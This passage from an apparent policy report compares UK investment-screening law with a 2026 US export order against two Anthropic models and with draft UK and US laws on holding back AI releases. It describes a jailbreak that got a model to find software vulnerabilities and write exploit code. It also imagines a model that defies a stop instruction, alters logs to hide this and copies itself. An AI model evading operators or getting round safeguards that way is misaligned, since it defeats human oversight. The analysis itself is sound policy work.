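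The government would at least have to tell the developer the outline of the case against it. In some proceedings that rely on secret evidence, the law entitles a company to enough information to instruct its lawyers effectively. The FTDI judges did not decide whether that standard applied to decisions under the Act, but held that the government had met it anyway. FTDI Holding had received a one-sentence description of the infrastructure risk and a link to a web page listing 13 broad sectors. It had replied that it could not find any critical infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products and asked which kind the government meant.

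By that standard, the developer might learn that its model could help someone attack the grid, but not which tests had shown this. It would still be better able to respond than LetterOne, which could not investigate what the Russian state might do. The developer can test its own model, then give the minister the results or offer to block the dangerous function.

But the developer could not easily show that the government's test was flawed. An AI model may succeed at a simulated attack because the simulation is unrealistically easy, and the developer's engineers might notice this at once if they saw the set-up. The special advocates could see it, but they are lawyers and could not ask those engineers about it. A release law could let independent experts with security clearance examine the tests on the developer's behalf.

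Courts might also defer less to a decision by a testing body such as AISI. Its technical knowledge would still deserve respect, but Farbey's argument about democratic accountability depended on an elected minister making the decision.

### What the disputed cases leave out

The litigation covers two of the 46 final orders from the Act's first four full years. Both orders forced sales long after the deals had completed, when the owners had enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit. A buyer that accepts conditions and completes its deal has less reason to sue, and one that withdraws after a call-in never receives a final order to challenge. No court appears to have ruled on an interim order or on a prohibition made before completion, the decisions most like holding back a model release.

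The judgments also show very little about the more than 1,000 deals a year that the government clears at the first stage. In FTDI's case, a case worker had the new owner's name but did not see why it mattered. Nobody outside government can tell from one oversight whether such mistakes are common.

Future cases may also differ because LetterOne and FTDI Holding both completed their purchases before the Act took effect, so they could not have used it to seek clearance first. The minister's power to call in purchases from that period expires in January 2027. After that, most buyers who challenge an order will have had the chance to notify the government before buying, and judges may have less sympathy for any who chose not to.

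## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a security hold on AI models

British ministers have never used the Act to hold back a frontier model. The US government did something similar in June 2026 under its export control law, when it barred foreigners from two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every user, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days.

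### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters, called classifiers, that blocked requests for help with possible cyberattacks.

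The US government had seen the models before their release on 9 June. It helped test Fable's safeguards alongside AISI and private organisations, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that officials had approved the launch. But the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites reports that the administration had tried to prevent the launch.

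Anthropic did not need approval in any case. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the arrangement was voluntary.

At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, in the wording published by News Times (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality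 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### An export law applied to model access

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

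The department gives this instruction in an "is informed" letter, which binds the recipient immediately and requires no public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the interim power in the 2018 Act.

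The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question to the developer's computers and receives an answer, but the weights stay there. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

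The rule on foreigners inside the United States raises a similar problem. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department might answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. However, the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the same rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

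The UK Act would face almost the same difficulty with paid access, because it is unclear whether a subscriber gains control of an asset. A law that named release as the trigger would avoid both arguments.

No court has decided whether the US order exceeded the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, made that argument, among others, when it sued the government on 23 June. The company dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

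### What the government told Anthropic

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, but he gave no evidence for it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The company inferred the rest from a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

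That report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code.

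If those tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese or Russian intelligence would have denied them very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the examples in the report. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock more of the abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave a different account. As Rozenshtein summarises it, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements mentions such a request. The person close to the company who spoke to Reuters said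 the administration contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the order. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a few hours to examine the problem before the letter arrived.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no other department had to approve a letter of this kind, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

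Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Safeguards can be strong in general and still have one serious gap, so the two accounts may be compatible. The department does not appear to have published an assessment that would show whether they are.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the results of any tests on rival models, in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether his department had given public notice and consulted other departments, as the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They requested a reply by 26 June, but it is unclear whether they received one.

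### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

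Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier works in more than 99 per cent of cases and that Fable 5 passes any blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, especially in routine coding and debugging.

Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its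 commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. It was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after giving up formal control.

Neither side said which of these steps persuaded the department. If it was the classifier, the order worked much like an instruction to repair a faulty product. If the promises about future models mattered more, the government used a temporary ban to obtain lasting cooperation that the law did not otherwise require.

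### The order beside the UK Act

Commentary on the order does not appear to discuss the Act, so the comparison below is an inference from the terms of each.

| Feature | UK Act | US order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Buyers in listed sectors must notify the government and wait | Anthropic had no duty to notify before launch, and the order took effect at once |
| Trigger | Someone gains control of an entity or asset | An export or transfer, which the department took to include a foreign person's access to the model |
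| Clock | 30 working days for the review, then up to 75 for an assessment, with pauses and agreed extensions | No time limit |
| Reasons | The minister must give reasons but may withhold sensitive details | Lutnick named the legal powers and the general risk, without evidence |
| Conditions | They must be necessary and proportionate to the risk from the deal | A licence for every transfer, then an approved list, then commitments that extend to future models |
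| Review | A company can ask the High Court for judicial review within 28 days | A customer sued, but no court ruled |
| Scope | One deal, with limited power over conduct abroad | Two named models and all foreign persons everywhere |
| Reversibility | The minister can vary or revoke an order but can usually call in a deal only once | The department can withdraw the control and impose it again |

The US order differs from the Act most in its timing. The Act makes buyers in listed sectors wait for approval before they complete a deal, whereas Anthropic had already launched the models when it had to withdraw them, so the order was closer to a product recall than to a release hold. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models as a service and had not published the weights.

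A British minister can also act quickly, as in the Upp case, where the minister made an interim order on the day of the call-in. But a call-in starts a statutory time limit, whereas Lutnick's order could have continued for as long as he chose. The American case moved much faster than British ones usually do. It lasted 18 days, 12 of them working days, while in 2025–26 the Investment Security Unit took a median of 11 working days just to accept a mandatory notice.

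The Act would not have guaranteed Anthropic a fuller explanation at the start. Even the reasons in a final order can be thin, as they were in FTDI's case. The Act protects companies through the stricter tests a minister must meet before making a final order. The US department never had to meet similar tests in public.

Proportionality would probably have been the hardest test for the order to pass. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians, British cyber defenders and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on military-intelligence grounds unprecedented. The approved list of 26 June suggests that the department could have used a narrower measure, at least for Mythos 5, although officials may have needed the fortnight to decide whom to trust.

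An order under the Act could hardly have secured the promises about future models either, because its conditions have to address the risk from one acquisition. The American arrangement is therefore more useful to a government worried about AI in general, but more dangerous for a developer, because a dispute over one model can lead to obligations covering all its later ones.

### Whether the order worked

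The favourable reading is that the government learned of a flaw, stopped access the same day and had a repair within 18 days, whereas a slower procedure would have left the flaw open while officials corresponded. On Sacks's account, the order also worked after a request had failed. During the shutdown, he said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026), which is roughly what happened.

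Critics reply that the repair proves little if the flaw was minor. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order was meant to stop attackers but harmed cyber defenders. Customers also lost access to a leading model without warning, for more than a third of the roughly seven weeks that such a model typically keeps its lead.

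The government's wider treatment of Anthropic has also made people doubt its motives for the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not show that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published criteria.

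Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. That is probably right if any jailbreak can trigger a recall, since Anthropic believes that no developer can yet prevent them all. The objection is weaker against a hold that applies only to serious jailbreaks.

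Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria would be how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. An authority with the power to hold back releases would need its own scale, because it could not sensibly let the company whose product it was holding judge how serious a flaw was.

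This single case shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours when the developer runs it as a service and obeys the law, and that the stop can be temporary. It doesn't show how often holds would prevent harm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days. It is also poor evidence of what a court would accept, since the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling.

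The US order is also less useful as a guide for Britain because Anthropic is an American company, so the US government could threaten it with criminal and civil penalties at home.

### GPT-5.6 and the force of a request

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners would have access at first, and OpenAI told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports.

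This was closer to a release hold than the order against Anthropic was, because it came before the public launch. It had no legal force, as far as anyone has disclosed, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models within hours. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who ignore the voluntary route now know his bureau can restrict access to their models.

OpenAI might have agreed anyway, so the case does not prove that the June order changed its behaviour. Still, companies are probably more likely to agree to a request from a government that has already used a compulsory power. But a company that agrees to a request receives no formal decision to challenge in court, and outsiders may never learn what the government asked for. The UK government also relies on requests, but it has no comparable power to use if a company refuses.

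### What the order meant for Britain

The House of Lords discussed the shutdown on 16 June, while both models were still offline. In Hansard's record of the discussion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer argued that Britain's growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security was creating a critical vulnerability. Another defended the Americans, saying that, as he understood it, they had acted urgently on a security flaw with the law available to them and had cut off their own companies too.

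The minister replied that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, and that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on the risks. She said the government was in touch with its US counterpart. When a peer asked whether the US would lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, she declined to discuss American export decisions. She also did not take up a suggestion that AISI should be given the power to delay launches.

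Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, warned that the US would restrict access again. He proposed that Britain train its own model, for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister preferred to build strength in parts of the industry that other countries depend on, such as AI hardware, and cited £1.6 billion of investment. No speaker named a British service that had stopped working, so the exchange is better evidence of political alarm than of damage.

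Britain's early access gave it information about the models but no say in whether they stayed available. The access could also be cut off. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models. The magazine gives no date or legal basis, so the block may have been a request to developers. It had ended, at least for AISI, by 12 October, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

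A statutory release hold in Britain could make such a dispute more serious. At present, if the US government stops a developer from sharing a model with AISI, the developer can still launch it in Britain untested. If UK law required testing first, the developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model off the British market.

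## Reports and draft laws on the test: national security or wider harm

The Act lets ministers intervene only against risks to national security. A hold on AI releases could use the same test or cover wider harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Parliament received a proposal of each kind in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI as a threat to national security, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, called for a much broader AI law.

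### What national security means under the Act

The Act deliberately leaves "national security" undefined. In their statement on how they expect to use the call-in power, ministers explain that governments have long left the term open to keep security powers flexible. They laid the current version of the statement before the UK Parliament on 21 May 2024. The statement's official web page, the UK government's *National security and investment* (2021), was last updated that day, so this version probably still applies in December.

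Ministers have in mind harms close to the three that Dan Spacie identified: disruption or dependency, damage to British capabilities, and help to a potential adversary. The harm can lie in the future, but ministers promise to use the power solely to protect national security.

Ministers then weigh three factors. Target risk depends on what the company or asset does, or could do. Acquirer risk depends on the buyer, including its past behaviour and any ties to a hostile state. Control risk depends on how much control the buyer would gain.

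The minister may review a deal even when one risk factor is low. In one of the statement's examples, a British investor buys 49 per cent of a start-up developing AI technology. The acquirer risk is probably low, although the fund's structure makes it unclear who ultimately owns it. The minister may still call in the deal because the technology could have military as well as civil uses.

### Which factors suit a model

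Target risk carries over to AI most easily. An authority would ask how someone could misuse a model, much as ministers ask how someone could misuse a chip design. It could also test the finished model, whereas a minister assessing a start-up often has to guess what its technology will become.

Acquirer risk is of little use as a test for a public launch, because there is no short list of recipients to examine. The authority could instead ask how well the developer screens its customers and protects the weights from theft. The statement already takes a similar approach to British companies with poor information security, which may create a risk by buying a sensitive business even though they mean no harm.

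For AI releases, control risk could measure how much access users get to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, while a subscriber can use it only on the developer's terms. But in AI policy, "control" usually means people's ability to direct a model and stop it. Ministers have had no reason to consider this kind of control under the Act, because the companies and patents they review do not act on their own.

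A public release would leave target risk as the main consideration, and investors have questioned whether that is enough. The BVCA, which represents private equity and venture capital firms, commented on what appears to be an earlier version of the statement. It argued that a credible threat required more than one of the three factors, and asked how a sensitive target could endanger the country if neither the buyer nor its degree of control was a concern.

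The 2024 statement partly answers that question. Ministers say some targets are so sensitive that they must investigate an acquisition regardless of the buyer. A release hold would have to go further than an investigation and let an authority block a model's release purely because of what the model can do.

Another rule in the statement would suit AI models, whose dangers may emerge only after release. When ministers examine a completed deal, they judge the risk at the time of their decision, even if it was lower when the purchase was made.

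### The case for a security test

A hold restricts a company before it has hurt anyone. That is easier to justify if the feared harm is grave and irreversible, such as an epidemic started with a model's help or a long failure of the electricity grid. A security test would focus the power on such cases and let most other models be released.

Recent warnings from the government fit the same description. In a letter the Prime Minister quoted on 30 November, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports the Prime Minister's claim that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said there was evidence that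 AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that forced some services offline.

These warnings are better support for a security test than for holding back any particular model. AISI called its conclusion about AI outpacing human control highly uncertain. Investigators may also have become better at detecting the use of AI in attacks, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. Holding back new models would not have stopped an attacker from using one already available.

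An authority could hardly publish tests that show how a model helps to make a weapon, but it would not need a law limited to national security to keep them secret. The secret procedure that the courts used in the LetterOne and FTDI cases depends on whether disclosure would harm national security, not on whether the decision was made under a security law. Under a wider AI law, the courts could therefore use that procedure for a weapons case and hear a discrimination case in the open.

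A security test also has better political prospects. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support Sobel's ban but left room for narrower measures against national security risks.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel presented the bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security priority and raise it during Britain's G20 presidency.

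The details below come from ControlAI's published draft, and the text Sobel presented may differ. The draft defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

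This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a machine cleverer than people. A system that outperformed every scientist would not meet it unless it could also overcome the state. Sobel and the same group had proposed an earlier amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, with a looser definition that included escaping human oversight and upsetting international stability.

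Because waiting for such a system to exist would be too late, the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources are measurable inputs to AI development. The minister would have to list computing power, and large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much each one used and, where known, for what purpose.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
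- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft lists one, the automation of AI research itself.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to pursue an accelerant intentionally. An individual could go to prison for life. Work meant to materially improve one of the four skills would count as helping to develop a superintelligence, and a good purpose would be no defence.

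The draft shows that a security test can be broad. A British company that trained a model to break into networks by itself, to help defenders find their weaknesses first, would apparently commit an offence. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company shared with partners for defensive work, might have been illegal to develop in Britain. Supporters could reply that the same skill helps attackers and that nobody can be sure only defenders will have it. Even so, the draft would prohibit work that developers now treat as routine.

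Most of the draft deals with development, but it also contains something close to a release hold. The minister could give an "emergency direction" if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to UK security. The direction could make a developer stop or change an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. The minister could renew it after reviewing the risk and giving Parliament reasons.

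The draft would require the minister to tell the developer what evidence or assessment the direction relied on, with no express exception for secrets. This is more generous to companies than the Act, which lets ministers withhold sensitive reasons, but a minister might give only a vague assessment to avoid disclosing how officials had tested the model.

The offences would apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, so the draft would restrict a London laboratory far more than a Californian one. The bill's supporters see it as a first step towards an international ban, which the draft would oblige the government to seek.

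More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons had listed the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, for 13 November. Five days after that date, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the Commons' first on the subject, so the second reading debate probably did not take place.

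A newspaper's description is weak evidence, but that would be a normal outcome for a private member's bill, which an MP introduces without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

### An American bill with a fixed list of risks

A US Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), took a more limited approach. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before their developers deployed them. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, introduced the bill on 19 December 2024 with four colleagues, including Democrats.

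The bill covered models available to users in the United States and trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model also had to be either general-purpose or built for work in fields such as biology, nuclear technology or cyber security. The bill defined deployment as giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, including by publishing its weights.

The bill allowed the office to consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and expressly barred it from requiring tests for anything else. This limit is much clearer than the Act's undefined "national security", because a developer would know that a dispute about jobs or political bias could not delay its model.

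Under the bill, officials would also measure a model's danger by comparing what a person could do with it against what the same person could do without any frontier model covered by the bill. A developer could not pass the test by showing that rivals' models were equally dangerous, which was a large part of Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June 2026. This baseline makes sense for a first law, when no dangerous model is yet on the market, but once several are available, holding back one more may achieve very little.

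Under the bill, the developer would have run tests designed by the government, submitted the results and given written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The office could then have chosen to open a review. It would have had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish the review, but the bill set no deadline for accepting it. The Act does not set one either, and the queue of notices awaiting acceptance has been growing.

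If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five risks, it could prohibit deployment. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face ten years in prison.

The bill did not expressly make a developer wait for the result. It banned deploying a model only after the office had prohibited it, so a developer that had done its tests and given notice could apparently launch while officials were still reviewing the model. Regulations might have added a waiting period. Without one, the developer would have been free to launch if the office missed its deadline, whereas a notifiable acquisition under the Act remains unapproved if the government misses its own.

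This would have been a serious weakness for published weights, since a prohibition on day 89 could not recall copies already made. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction.

### The case for a wider test

None of these approaches would help someone refused a job by a biased system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI endangers people's right to challenge decisions about them, because organisations often do not disclose how they use it and offer no effective way to object. It considered the risks especially acute for Black and minority ethnic people, and it also considered the threat to privacy serious.

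These harms can be severe without threatening the state. A system that wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred might affect many thousands of people, each with a small claim, little evidence and no knowledge of the others. The Equality Act 2010 already forbids discrimination in hiring, but a person who does not know that software made the decision is unlikely to bring a claim under it.

The committee therefore wants a law that sorts AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would have few obligations, systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance, and some uses would be illegal. It suggests that the bans could cover subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with the details decided after a public consultation. It also thinks that having a person nominally involved in an automated decision is not enough to protect anyone.

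Prior approval would be a release hold with a far wider reach than a security test. The main practical objection is that discrimination usually depends on how an organisation uses a model. The same system might draft emails for one company and unfairly reject job applicants for another. An authority examining it before release would have to consider thousands of possible uses, and could delay them all because one might be discriminatory.

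The committee's plan partly meets this objection, because it would put duties on everyone from the designer to the final user. An authority could allow the release of a general-purpose model but require approval for a recruitment product built on it. That would protect job applicants without delaying the model for everyone else. This approach would not work if the fault lay in the model itself and affected every product, but an authority could usually order a repair later, whereas it could not undo an epidemic.

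The better test may therefore be whether anyone could repair the harm in time. Some breaches of rights are also irreversible. If a developer published weights from which anyone could extract medical records, no later order could make the records private again. A test based on grave and irreversible harm would cover that model, but a test limited to national security probably would not.

### Arguments over the security label

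A security test might be applied broadly if the law didn't define "national security". Ministers already count dependence on a supplier and erosion of Britain's technological capabilities as possible security risks in company deals. By the same reasoning, a minister could hold back a popular American model because British firms relied on it too heavily. That concern may be reasonable, but it is very different from the risk of biological weapons. A list like the one in the US bill would prevent this, though Parliament would have to update it when a new kind of danger appeared.

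Treating a decision as a matter of national security also makes it harder to check. In the LetterOne and FTDI cases, judges gave great weight to ministers' views of security, and the companies could not see all the evidence. If a minister held back a model because it discriminated, the developer could have its own experts repeat the tests and challenge the results in public. Some evidence, such as weapons tests, would be unsafe to publish under any label. That is a reason to keep those particular documents secret, but it does not justify treating every AI decision as a security decision.

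A security minister might also be a poor judge of harms caused by the state. The police might value a model that tracked people across a city's cameras, while everyone else might see it as a threat. Public bodies must respect human rights when they use such a system, but a minister applying a security test would have no reason to hold it back from release.

Supporters of a security test can answer that one law need not deal with everything. Sobel's two roles suggest that he sees no contradiction in having both kinds. Parliament could first pass a hold confined to catastrophic risks, then deal with discrimination through duties on employers and other users. But it might never get round to the second step. The Prime Minister's four principles for an international agreement, published by 10 Downing Street, refer to human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from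 "bad actors", but do not mention discrimination or privacy.

Parliament would still need to set a threshold, whichever test it chose. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten weaknesses in UK safeguards and put the lack of definitions for unacceptable harms and risk thresholds first. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

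### Three models under each test

The table shows how the tests would apply to three hypothetical models. The answers are inferences from the texts, and those in the last column are for a hypothetical law based on the human rights committee's recommendations.

| What the model does | Security test as broad as the Act's | U.S. Senate bill | ControlAI draft | Human rights test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
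| Helps users break into computer networks | Hold possible if the attacks could cause serious damage | Prohibition possible if safeguards are too weak | Emergency direction possible if the model can break in largely by itself | Perhaps, because break-ins expose private data |
| Discriminates against job applicants | No hold | No prohibition | No direction | Prior approval needed if hiring counts as high-risk |
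| Evades its operator's instructions | Hold possible only if it could also do grave harm | Prohibition possible only if this creates one of the five risks | Direction possible only if it also has a dangerous listed skill | Unclear, because it may not have affected anyone's rights |

The first model is the easiest case for a security test, but the drafts would still treat it differently. Suppose it writes attack code that only an experienced hacker can turn into a working break-in. The US bill could cover the model, because it would make the hacker more dangerous. Under ControlAI's draft, the model would lack the relevant skill, because a person would still be directing the important steps. If the user only had to name a hospital and the model did the rest, both drafts would cover it.

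The security test is a poor fit for the hiring model. A minister might argue that the model endangered security if the Ministry of Defence used it to choose staff, but that would stretch the test and still cover only a small part of the problem. The human rights test covers the problem directly. Even under that test, an authority would probably do better to stop the recruitment product than to hold back the underlying model.

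The third model is the hardest to classify. During a test, it might carry on with a task after its operator tells it to stop, then alter the log to hide this. It would be a faulty product if it could do little outside the test, but it may be a danger to the country if it could also break into other computers and copy itself there. To make a final order under the Act, a minister would have to find that release would probably create a risk to national security, and one incident in a test might not be enough evidence for that finding.

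Defying a private operator is not enough to meet the definition in ControlAI's draft, because the authorities it refers to are state bodies. The draft's four listed skills also leave out evasion, though the minister could add it through regulations approved by Parliament. A law meant to prevent loss of control would do better to name the danger directly, for example by allowing a hold whenever tests show that a model both evades instructions and has the skills to do serious damage if it escapes.

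## Reports and official statements on who should decide: minister, regulator or testing institute

Someone would have to decide whether a particular model met whatever test Parliament chose for holding back a release, usually before anyone knew how the public would use the model. In 2026 a group of MPs proposed that a minister should decide in emergencies, a Commons committee wanted a new regulator, and a peer wanted the AI Security Institute (AISI) to have the power. The government has so far declined to give anyone this power.

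### A minister decides

Tests can show what a model can do, but not how much risk the country should accept to have it. The democratic argument is that someone voters can remove should make that choice, which is also one reason Mrs Justice Farbey gave such weight to the minister's view in LetterOne's case. The government has used similar language. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street. He was arguing for international rules, not for ministers to approve each model, but the principle could support both.

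A minister can also combine technical evidence with secret intelligence. AISI might find that a model can help plan an attack on a power station, while the security services might know whether anyone is planning one. The services could brief a regulator with security-cleared staff, but they might share less with a new body than with a minister they already advise.

Speed is a weaker argument for having a minister decide, because any other body with the power to impose a temporary stop could also do so quickly. The minister made the interim order on Upp on the day of the call-in, but the final order took another seven and a half months.

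The closest AI proposal to the Act's arrangement is an emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch". Alex Sobel proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 MPs supported it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would have let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before resuming.

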